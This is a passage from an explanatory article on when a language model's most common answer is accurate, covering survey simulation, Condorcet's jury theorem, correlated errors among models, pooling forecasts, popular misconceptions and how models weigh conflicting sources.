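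Because simulated answers vary too little, they can't be used to estimate how many people hold extreme or minority views. For the same reason, researchers who used them to plan a real survey would recruit too few people. In the ChatGPT experiment, calculations based on the simulated answers showed that 33 respondents would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting a rise in hostility between party supporters since 2012. Calculations based on the real answers put the number at about 300.

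A simulation that gets the differences between groups wrong can't show which groups support a policy or what predicts their views. In the ChatGPT experiment, 48% of the estimated relationships between a personal characteristic and a feeling differed significantly from those in the real survey. In about a third of these cases, the sign was reversed. Such errors also undermine the original argument for silicon sampling, because reweighting by population share can correct for a skewed corpus only if the model's answers for each group are right.

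A simulation can still be useful when nobody treats its answers as data about the public. Lam and colleagues suggest using simulations to come up with hypotheses or to test a survey's wording before real people see it.

### What real survey data can repair

The simplest repair is to shift every answer by the same amount. If a small survey of real people shows that a model's ratings are two points too high in every region, subtracting two points corrects each region's average. This doesn't fix answers that vary too little, or a difference between north and south that is the reverse of the real one.

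Fine-tuning on a country's survey results can have similarly limited effects. *Population Fidelity* trained six models on German or Mexican answers to questions other than those used for testing. Training on Mexican answers moved the models' average answers for Mexico slightly closer to the survey, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on German answers made the averages less accurate when the models wrote out their answers. For both countries, the models became worse at matching how much groups differed and no better at identifying where those differences occurred.

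This isn't surprising, because the training answers came from national totals, which show how Mexicans answered overall but not whether older or younger Mexicans were more likely to agree. Training one small model on full distributions of answers kept more of the group differences, though the researchers warn that this comparison wasn't controlled. Even when that model was trained on answers broken down by subgroup, the pattern of differences remained its main weakness.

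Another fix, tried by Liu and colleagues, is to take a weighted average of the model's stated percentages and its answer probabilities. They chose weights that would usually keep the model's actual answer as the favourite. The evenness of the combined answers was 0.73, close to the human figure of 0.75, and their favourite matched the model's answer 96% of the time. But on average they were slightly further from the real distributions than the stated percentages alone, with 34% of the total in the wrong place instead of 29%. The method makes the two kinds of answer more consistent with each other, but it can't correct a favourite that was wrong from the start. Raising the temperature can't either, because it flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

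A model needs more than demographics to predict an individual's answers. In Taiwan, Ku and colleagues gave language models each person's answers to 28 questions and asked them to predict 14 others. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer and 58% for a random forest trained on real data from the same population. A statistical model given only demographic facts also got 47%, so nearly all the useful information was in the other answers. The real data made a large difference on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where the language models averaged 23% and the random forest got 56%. Other researchers gave models two-hour interviews with people, and the models matched those people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people did themselves when they retook the survey two weeks later.

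Real answers can also help a model fill gaps in a survey. Wang, Guo and McCarty took a survey of 946 Florida residents about their preparations for Hurricane Milton, hid some of the answers, and had a model estimate them using other respondents' answers. The model's typical error was slightly smaller than that of the best standard method (1.44 compared with 1.50). Its errors nearly cancelled out overall, partly because errors in different groups had opposite signs. The estimates were systematically too low for people with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability, which a check of the overall average would have missed.

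## When is the most common answer more accurate than the people who gave it?

At temperature 0, a language model roughly gives the answer that writers in the relevant part of its corpus give most often. On a question of fact, the popularity of that answer matters only as evidence that it is true. How far we should believe it depends on whether the majority is more reliable than the individual writers.

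### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose $n$ people, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they outnumber the rest.

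| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Voting therefore amplifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. The majority of a large crowd is almost always right if its members are each right slightly more than half the time, and almost always wrong if they are right slightly less than half the time.

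Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most people get the question wrong. Whether it is can depend more on how the mistakes are spread than on how many people make them. Suppose 20% of people know the answer. If the other 80% split evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 8%, and the right one is the most common. If they split evenly between two, each wrong answer gets 40%, twice the share of the right one.

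### When people make the same mistakes

The theorem assumes that voters err independently. Suppose instead that all 101 voters in the table repeat one voter's answer on 30% of questions and vote independently on the rest. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 76% of the time instead of 84%. Adding voters can't raise that figure above 86.5%, because the majority is still right only 55% of the time on the copied questions.

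For numerical estimates, a formula gives the number of independent judgements that a group is worth. If $n$ estimates have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $r$ between any two, the variance of their mean is $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The mean of $m$ independent estimates has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

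If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred answers is about as accurate as averaging nine independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is more accurate than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. In general, the limit is $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. The formula also assumes that the errors aren't biased in one direction overall, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

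People's errors become correlated when they see one another's answers. In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 people answered each factual question five times, and some could see other participants' estimates between rounds. Those who could see them gave increasingly similar estimates and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. It now contained fewer independent judgements, and an outsider could easily have mistaken the narrow range of answers for knowledge.

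People who write on the web see one another's answers all the time. If 200 articles repeat a figure from the same press release, they contain only one judgement about that figure. Removing duplicates from a corpus helps only when the articles are nearly identical, but journalists usually rephrase the press release.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Training a language model can have the same effect as holding a vote. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained three small models on transcripts of games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300, and the third's up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a transcript, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The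 researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always picks its most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500. They outperformed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures. The 1500 model played only about as well as the players it had learned from.

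An invented example shows why temperature matters. Two players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 45% of the time and otherwise blunders, but their blunders differ. A model that imitates the pair perfectly gives the good move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. At temperature 1 it plays the good move 45% of the time, so it is as strong as its sources. At temperature 0.5 it plays the good move 57% of the time, and at temperature 0 it always does. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the sources have equal weights, such a model's expected score at temperature 1 is the average of its sources' scores, so it can't be higher than the best source's score.

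In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium of weak players shouts loudest. Each player sometimes blunders, but most of them rarely blunder at the same time. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It gained most in a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt its chances.

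Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model did not improve on its sources because stronger players vary less. A player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, and a vote removes those mistakes. Players rated 1500 tend to miss the same things, so a vote doesn't bring them up to the level of a player rated 2000. In support, the researchers found that in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, moves varied least in the 1500 data and most in the 1000 data.

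This evidence is indirect. It covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The three models also reached similar strengths, so 1500 may be roughly the highest rating a model of this size can reach without seeing the board. Either way, the experiment shows that a model can be better than each of its sources, and that random errors in the data are easier to overcome than shared ones.

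### A hundred writers who each know a fifth of the facts

Abreu and colleagues ran the test on factual knowledge instead of chess. They took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a pretrained model couldn't already have learned the answers. Then they created simulated experts, each with its own copy of the database. Each fact in a copy had a fixed probability of being correct. Otherwise, the program replaced the correct entity with another of the same type, such as the wrong country. The researchers generated short paragraphs from the experts' copies and trained GPT-2 on ten million of them.

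With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected from the chess example. About 80 of the 100 experts were wrong about any given fact, but they gave different wrong answers, so the 20 or so who were right usually formed the largest group.

A model may also answer questions that none of its sources could. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that founder was born. Abreu and colleagues asked a model with a billion parameters two-step questions that needed facts from two experts, such as where a company's founder was born. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step. Nobody had written these answers, so they can't be the most common ones in the text.

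### What if the writers share a misconception?

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, in which case taking the most common answer may not help. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know.

They state the condition for two writers, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the score that writer $a$ would get on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the writer's weight in the mixture formula, meaning the probability that $a$ is the one writing in that context. For a model at temperature 1 to outscore both writers on a set of questions, the following must hold on average over the questions:

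$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\,\big] > 0$$

The condition means that the writer who knows more about a question must tend to write more about it. The model's score on each question is a weighted average of the two writers' scores. It beats $a$ overall only if the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_b(x)-r_a(x))$ is positive, and it beats $b$ only if the average of $g(a \mid x)(r_a(x)-r_b(x))$ is positive. Adding these two inequalities gives the condition.

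Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 40% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each of them scores 65%. The model's score depends on who writes about what:

| Share of the text in each field written by the person who knows it | Model's score at temperature 1 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
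| 50% | 65% | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |

(The last column assumes that each writer always gives the same answer to the same question.)

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model will be more accurate than every person it learned from. If the lawyer were also right 90% of the time about medicine and each still wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the condition would hold, but the model would score 85% at temperature 1 and the lawyer 90%.

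Suppose a share $k$ of people know the answer to a question, everyone else believes the same falsehood, and those who know write $m$ times as much about the question per person. At temperature 0, the model gives the true answer only if $km > 1-k$. If 10% of people know the answer, they have to write more than nine times as much per person as everyone else, and if 1% know, more than 99 times as much.

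Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of specialisation with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model could reach nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. But even when experts strayed furthest from what they knew, one with no knowledge of a topic was only a fifth as likely to write a given fact about it as one with complete knowledge. The wrong facts also seem to have come from the same kind of random swap as before. So the experiment shows that specialisation helps, but it doesn't directly test what happens when nearly every non-expert believes the same falsehood.

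These experiments use an invented world, so they can't show which parts of the web meet the condition. Writing about Latin grammar, organic chemistry and programming probably does. Few people write about Latin grammar or organic chemistry without knowing something about it. People who answer programming questions can run their code before they post it, and a faulty program can fail in many different ways. In such fields, people who don't know the answer mostly stay quiet, and the mistakes of those who do write are scattered.

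The most common answer is less reliable on topics such as diet, crime rates and foreign countries, because almost anyone may write about them and many people repeat what they have heard. Reporting bias can make this worse, since people who wrongly believe that a crime rate has doubled are more likely to write about it than people who know that it has hardly changed. Popular misconceptions are the extreme case, because many writers give the same wrong answer.

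Because the wording of a question changes the writers' weights, the condition can also hold for one wording and fail for another.

### Does asking several models restore independence?

Asking several models from different companies can help when one model's answer is a vote that may be wrong, but only if the models make different mistakes. Many were trained on much the same text, so they may make the same ones.

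Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar the mistakes are. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether something would happen before a certain date. All the questions already had known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74, 0.75 or 0.82, depending on the pair, with a mean of 0.77. The effective number of forecasters among the three is therefore

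$$\frac{3}{1+2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

Some questions may have had outcomes that the models had seen in training, but leaving out the likely cases hardly changed the result. A more serious caveat is that the correlation includes errors from events that neither forecaster could foresee. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1. Averaging can't remove that uncertainty, so the effective number is still a fair measure of what pooling achieves. But the correlation of 0.77 overstates how often the models make the same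 avoidable mistake.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, because they show whether models pick the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard where each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Any test-takers would agree to some extent, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models with the same developer or architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

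Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested how this affects a vote. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, without web access. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini alone was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often wasn't the most popular one.

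Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore true only for someone who already knows which model is best. Fifteen independent voters with the same average would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so correlated errors eliminated most of the possible gain. Flaws in the test explain some of the shared failures. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document missing from the prompt or to a court ruling from after the models' training, and one had a misprint in an answer option.

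### Thirty answers from one model

Asking one model many times helps even less than asking several models, according to Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high counts as equally wrong as one ten times too low.

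Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. One model's answers to a question scatter around a central value that is usually wrong, so pooling them removes the scatter but not the error in that central value.

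The effective number of judgements shows how little pooling adds:

| Judgements pooled | Correlation of errors | Number pooled | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, by the typical figures that Spiro cites | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Three companies' models on forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Answers from one model to Fermi questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
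| Answers from different models to Fermi questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |

Pooling answers from different models worked somewhat better than pooling repeated answers from one model. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made up of only one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but didn't noticeably improve the pooled estimate.

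Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models debate, and the result was much the same as Lorenz and colleagues found with people. After two rounds in which copies of a model saw one another's answers, the spread of the answers had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared was unchanged.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error. The researchers can't say how much of the rest comes from training on similar text. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and couldn't use extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

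### The median can beat the most common answer

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, found a much larger benefit from asking one model repeatedly. They asked ten older models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup, and compared four ways of getting a final answer. Taking the median of 30 answers worked best:

| Model | Median of 30 answers | Most common of 30 answers | Mean of 30 answers | Single answer at temperature 0 |
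|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 49% | 140% | 455,578% | 2,916% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 107% | 312% | 655% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 107% | 129% | 104% |

(The figures are average errors as a percentage of the true value, over 15 questions.)

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chuang and colleagues measured error in a way that lets one absurd answer dominate the average, whereas such an answer barely affects a median. Pooling also helps most when a model's answers vary widely between attempts, as those of weaker models did, and GPT-4 gained almost nothing. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave their own models the marble questions, the median improvement was again only about 2%, although one model improved by 22%.

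For numbers, then, the most common answer isn't necessarily the best summary of a crowd's answers. But no summary can correct a bias the whole crowd shares. When Chuang and colleagues predicted Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 vote in each US state, medians gave the most accurate results of the methods they tried, but those results still favoured the Democrats overall.

### When agreement between models is informative

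In mathematics, agreement between different models is a good sign that an answer is right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, drew 12 answers to each problem from the model Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer was right 37% of the time, and the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 57% of the time. No way of choosing could have done better, because none of the 12 answers to the other problems was right. A majority vote among 32 answers from one model solved 43% of the problems, while a majority vote among the four models, with one answer each, solved 70%. With only 30 problems, a single problem changes a score by more than three percentage points, but the panel also did better on a set of 674 olympiad problems.

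The panel's errors weren't independent either. The correlation between being wrong was 0.47 for models from different developers, compared with 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. Agreement works in spite of this because failing on the same problem is different from giving the same wrong answer. Liu separates the two:

$$P(\text{all } M \text{ models give the same wrong answer}) = P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong}) \times s^M$$

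Here $s$ is the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives one particular popular wrong answer. If four models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 2.6% of problems. With a correlation of 0.47, this rises to 18% under Liu's model of their errors. At that correlation, all four give that popular wrong answer on only 1.1% of problems if $s$ is 0.5, but on 12% if $s$ is 0.9, as it might be for a common misconception.

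The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to the competition problems, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a broad test of academic knowledge. On the science questions, Liu found that they had applied the same textbook convention or rule of thumb. On the broad test, they shared wrong answers partly because multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong. The reliability of a unanimous answer so depends on the subject. The models were unanimous on 85% of a standard set of mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Only 77% of the unanimous answers were right on the science questions, and 70% on the broad test.

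Liu also notes that a panel's vote doesn't beat its best model when that model is much stronger than the others, as happened with Colombian law.

### Pooling forecasts

Forecasting is a harder case because nobody can check an answer in advance. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a live tournament and found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of a crowd of 925 people. The questions were about future events, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. But with only 31 questions, a sizeable difference could easily go undetected.

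Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used more questions and got a less favourable result. He collected probabilities from 15 models for questions on the prediction market Manifold. To rule out memorised answers, he compared pooling methods on 94 questions settled after the latest date in any model's training data. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

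| Method | Brier score on 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Weights learned from earlier questions | 0.241 |

The simple average and the median that Schoenegger and colleagues had used both did worse than saying 50% every time. Using logistic regression to learn weights for the models from 160 earlier questions brought the score just below 0.25, but the weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

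Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get large weights, while a model's own accuracy made almost no difference. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so when one of them gave a high probability, the combined forecast went down. A model with consistent and distinctive errors can therefore be useful to someone who has a record of past outcomes.

The human traders were far more accurate. On 208 questions from a longer period, the market's closing prices scored 0.098, compared with 0.266 for the models' average. Part of the gap comes from news that reached the traders after the models' training ended. When Douven used market prices from the date a model's training data ended, each model's score was still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's.

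### Using more than the number of votes

If we know how accurate each voter is, we can do better than counting votes equally. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that when errors are independent and a question has $K$ possible answers in random order, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability $x$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the better voter outweighs five of the weaker ones combined, but not six. If all voters are equally accurate, the rule is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

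Another method, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 for questions the majority gets wrong, also asks people how they expect others to answer. It then picks the answer that is more popular than people expected. One such question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect 80% of others to agree. The other 35% say no, but expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. On average, people expect 23.5% to say no. Since 35% actually do, the method picks "no". It works because people who know the truth often also know what everyone else believes.

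Ai and colleagues adapted this method to language models. They calculated from many earlier questions how often one model gives an answer when another does, instead of asking the models for their expectations. Used this way, the method did worse than a majority vote. The researchers show that this is expected when models are better than chance and err independently, because they then have no shared mistake for the method to correct.

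Reversing the rule gave better results. If two models are always right and two guess at random between two options, a majority vote with ties broken at random is right 87.5% of the time, the original rule 75%, and the reversed rule 100%. When the vote is tied, the reversed rule in effect picks the answer given by the pair that usually agree with each other, and in this example only the two good models do.

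On the academic test MMLU, the reversed rule raised the accuracy of four models from 89.3% to 90.0%. Estimating the models' accuracy from their agreement with each other, and then applying the weights above, raised it to 90.4%. The best single model scored 91.0%, but identifying it would have required the correct answers.

These methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, which is risky when models share a misconception. Ai and colleagues also separately analysed the questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The majority was right on 17% of them and the weighted vote on 25%. Douven's weights instead favour models that err differently from the rest, but he could calculate them only because he knew how earlier questions had turned out. Without some known answers, neither counting votes nor tracking which models agree with each other can reliably distinguish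 shared knowledge from a shared mistake.

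## When sources disagree, does a model follow repetition or reliability?

Many people wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, or that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building could kill someone. If most people who write about these things share the mistake, a model that predicts its training text well should repeat it.

### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first. An answer counted as true if it made no false statement, so "No comment" was true but uninformative. The person they asked gave true answers to 94% of the questions they tried, and answers that were both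 true and informative to 87%. GPT-3 did far worse, and its larger versions gave fewer true answers:

| Size of GPT-3 | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |

Lin and colleagues asked different-sized versions of a language model what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers call the largest version's answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the training text. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should produce more imitative falsehoods.

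Their control questions support this explanation. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Other model families, which the researchers hadn't used to select the questions, also got worse with size.

However, part of the decline comes from the scoring. Small models often avoided falsehoods by giving irrelevant answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed above 1.3 billion parameters. Scoring also affects the study's best result, in which a prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's true answers from 20% to 58%. Most of that gain came from noncommittal answers, and the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Scoring can't explain the whole decline, because larger models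 also did worse when they had to choose among fixed answers.

Newer models don't fit this pattern. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave four recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 30B, an updated version of the test with two options per question. With search results in the prompt, the models got 81 to 85% right. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores aren't comparable with those from 2021. The questions have also been public long enough for the models to have trained on them.

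When the researchers pointed out contradictions among the search results and asked the models to answer again, scores rose to between 83% and 89%. But the models sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. One model first answered correctly that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore and illegal only to import or sell it. It then changed its answer, citing four documents which stated that chewing gum is illegal there.

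### Training on contradictory text

TruthfulQA doesn't measure how often each misconception appears in the corpus, so it can't show whether training favors true statements over equally common false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

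His hypothesis came from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in less space. One compact rule, such as the rule for multiplication, produces all the correct answers, but the model has to memorise random errors one at a time, so training might favour the correct answers. This advantage should disappear if the errors also follow a compact rule.

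Researchers usually test such a preference by checking whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. Suppose there are ten possible errors for each problem, and the model can't tell which one the corpus contains. A model that only reproduces frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer wins every comparison, although half of the probability is on wrong answers, just as in the corpus. To avoid this problem, he compares the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

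$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model with no preference scores 50%, however many errors are possible. These are the results for the two kinds of error, along with the usual comparison:

| Model size | Correct share, random errors | Correct answer wins the usual comparison, random errors | Correct share, one false rule per type of problem |
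|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 19% | 72% | 44% |
| 12 million | 32% | 84% | 46% |
| 26 million | 44% | 89% | 46% |
| 86 million | 59% | 87% | 49% |

The usual comparison suggests a strong preference for truth at every size. By the stricter measure, only the largest of these models preferred the correct answer to random errors, and only by nine points. (The low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they prefer errors, because such models also give a lot of probability to answers that never appeared in training.)

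When the errors followed one false rule, the models did not favor the correct solutions. Some shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, gave similar results, with a correct share of 55 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a false rule.

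The outcome then depended on frequency. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The usual comparison is fair here because each problem has only one possible false answer.

Krestnikov no longer claims that compression explains the results. If it did, the model should give the correct answer more probability when the false rule takes more space to store. He tested rules with 1 to 64 stored numbers, and the correct share did not rise as the rules grew. It depended more on whether the model could learn to predict which error would appear. When one visible digit determined the error, the correct share fell to 43 to 45%, although the correct answer was still more probable than that particular error. The main finding did not hold for one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in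 a solution. With that rule, the 86-million model gave the correct answer a share of 56%.

At temperature 0, scattered errors are still divided among different wrong answers, as in the theory of majority voting. The models with 86 million parameters solved 53% of test problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with a false rule.

A misconception such as the one about knuckles resembles the false rule, because everyone who holds it gives the same answer. If 60% of the relevant text repeats it, these experiments give no reason to expect that a model trained on that text will favour the other 40%. In real corpora, a false medical claim can also conflict with textbooks and trial results, which may help the model favour the truth. The experiments mostly leave out such conflicts. Adding verification steps to the solutions did make the model favour correct answers more in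 the usual comparison, but Krestnikov hasn't checked this with the stricter measure. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

### Contradictory documents in the prompt

When an assistant searches the web, its prompt contains documents, often with their sources, that may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as the capital of Poland. The more often the fact's subject appeared in the training data, the more likely the models were to keep the original answer. Post-training strengthened this tendency in some model families and weakened it in others. Unrelated text in the prompt could also change the result.

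In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on invented people, places and organisations, so that the models could not answer from memory. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as someone's nationality, and asked which value was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

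Repetition reversed this ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the social media users' version | Average change in probability compared with one user and one table |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6 points |

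With two copies of the table, every model favoured the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government's version. So the models responded mostly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people who supported the claim. A reader would normally give more weight to a second witness than to a second copy, because only the witness adds evidence.

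Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with and without the repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78 to 79%. The tests required an immediate choice between fixed answers, so models that reason before answering might do better.

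Models showed much weaker preferences among real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site had given a different answer and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and only 0.07 with its popularity.

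Mixing questions with very large and very small answers could weaken such correlations. But when the researchers compared sites on the same question, with the same error in the claim, the more reliable site caused the larger change only 51 to 52% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. A government agency and an anonymous user differ more obviously than two news sites do, and the models in Schuster and colleagues' study had no prior answers to the questions.

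Part of the problem is that models are poor at judging which sites are reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with a measure that combines several existing sets of ratings. The models also didn't fully follow their own ratings. The correlation between a model's rating of a site and the change in its answer was only 0.46. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false claims but no better at distinguishing between sources. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

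The experiment can't show how much this harms users. The researchers assigned true and false claims to sites regardless of the sites' reliability, so taking the source into account would not have made a model more accurate, although it presumably would on the real web.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) used sources that differed more obviously in quality. They generated documents about invented subjects in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a fan fiction site, labelled each with a web address, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models used the fan fiction anyway or, in the second task, failed to give the encyclopedia's answer.

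| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when only the fan fiction contains an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Answer a question on which the encyclopedia and the fan fiction disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a factual summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

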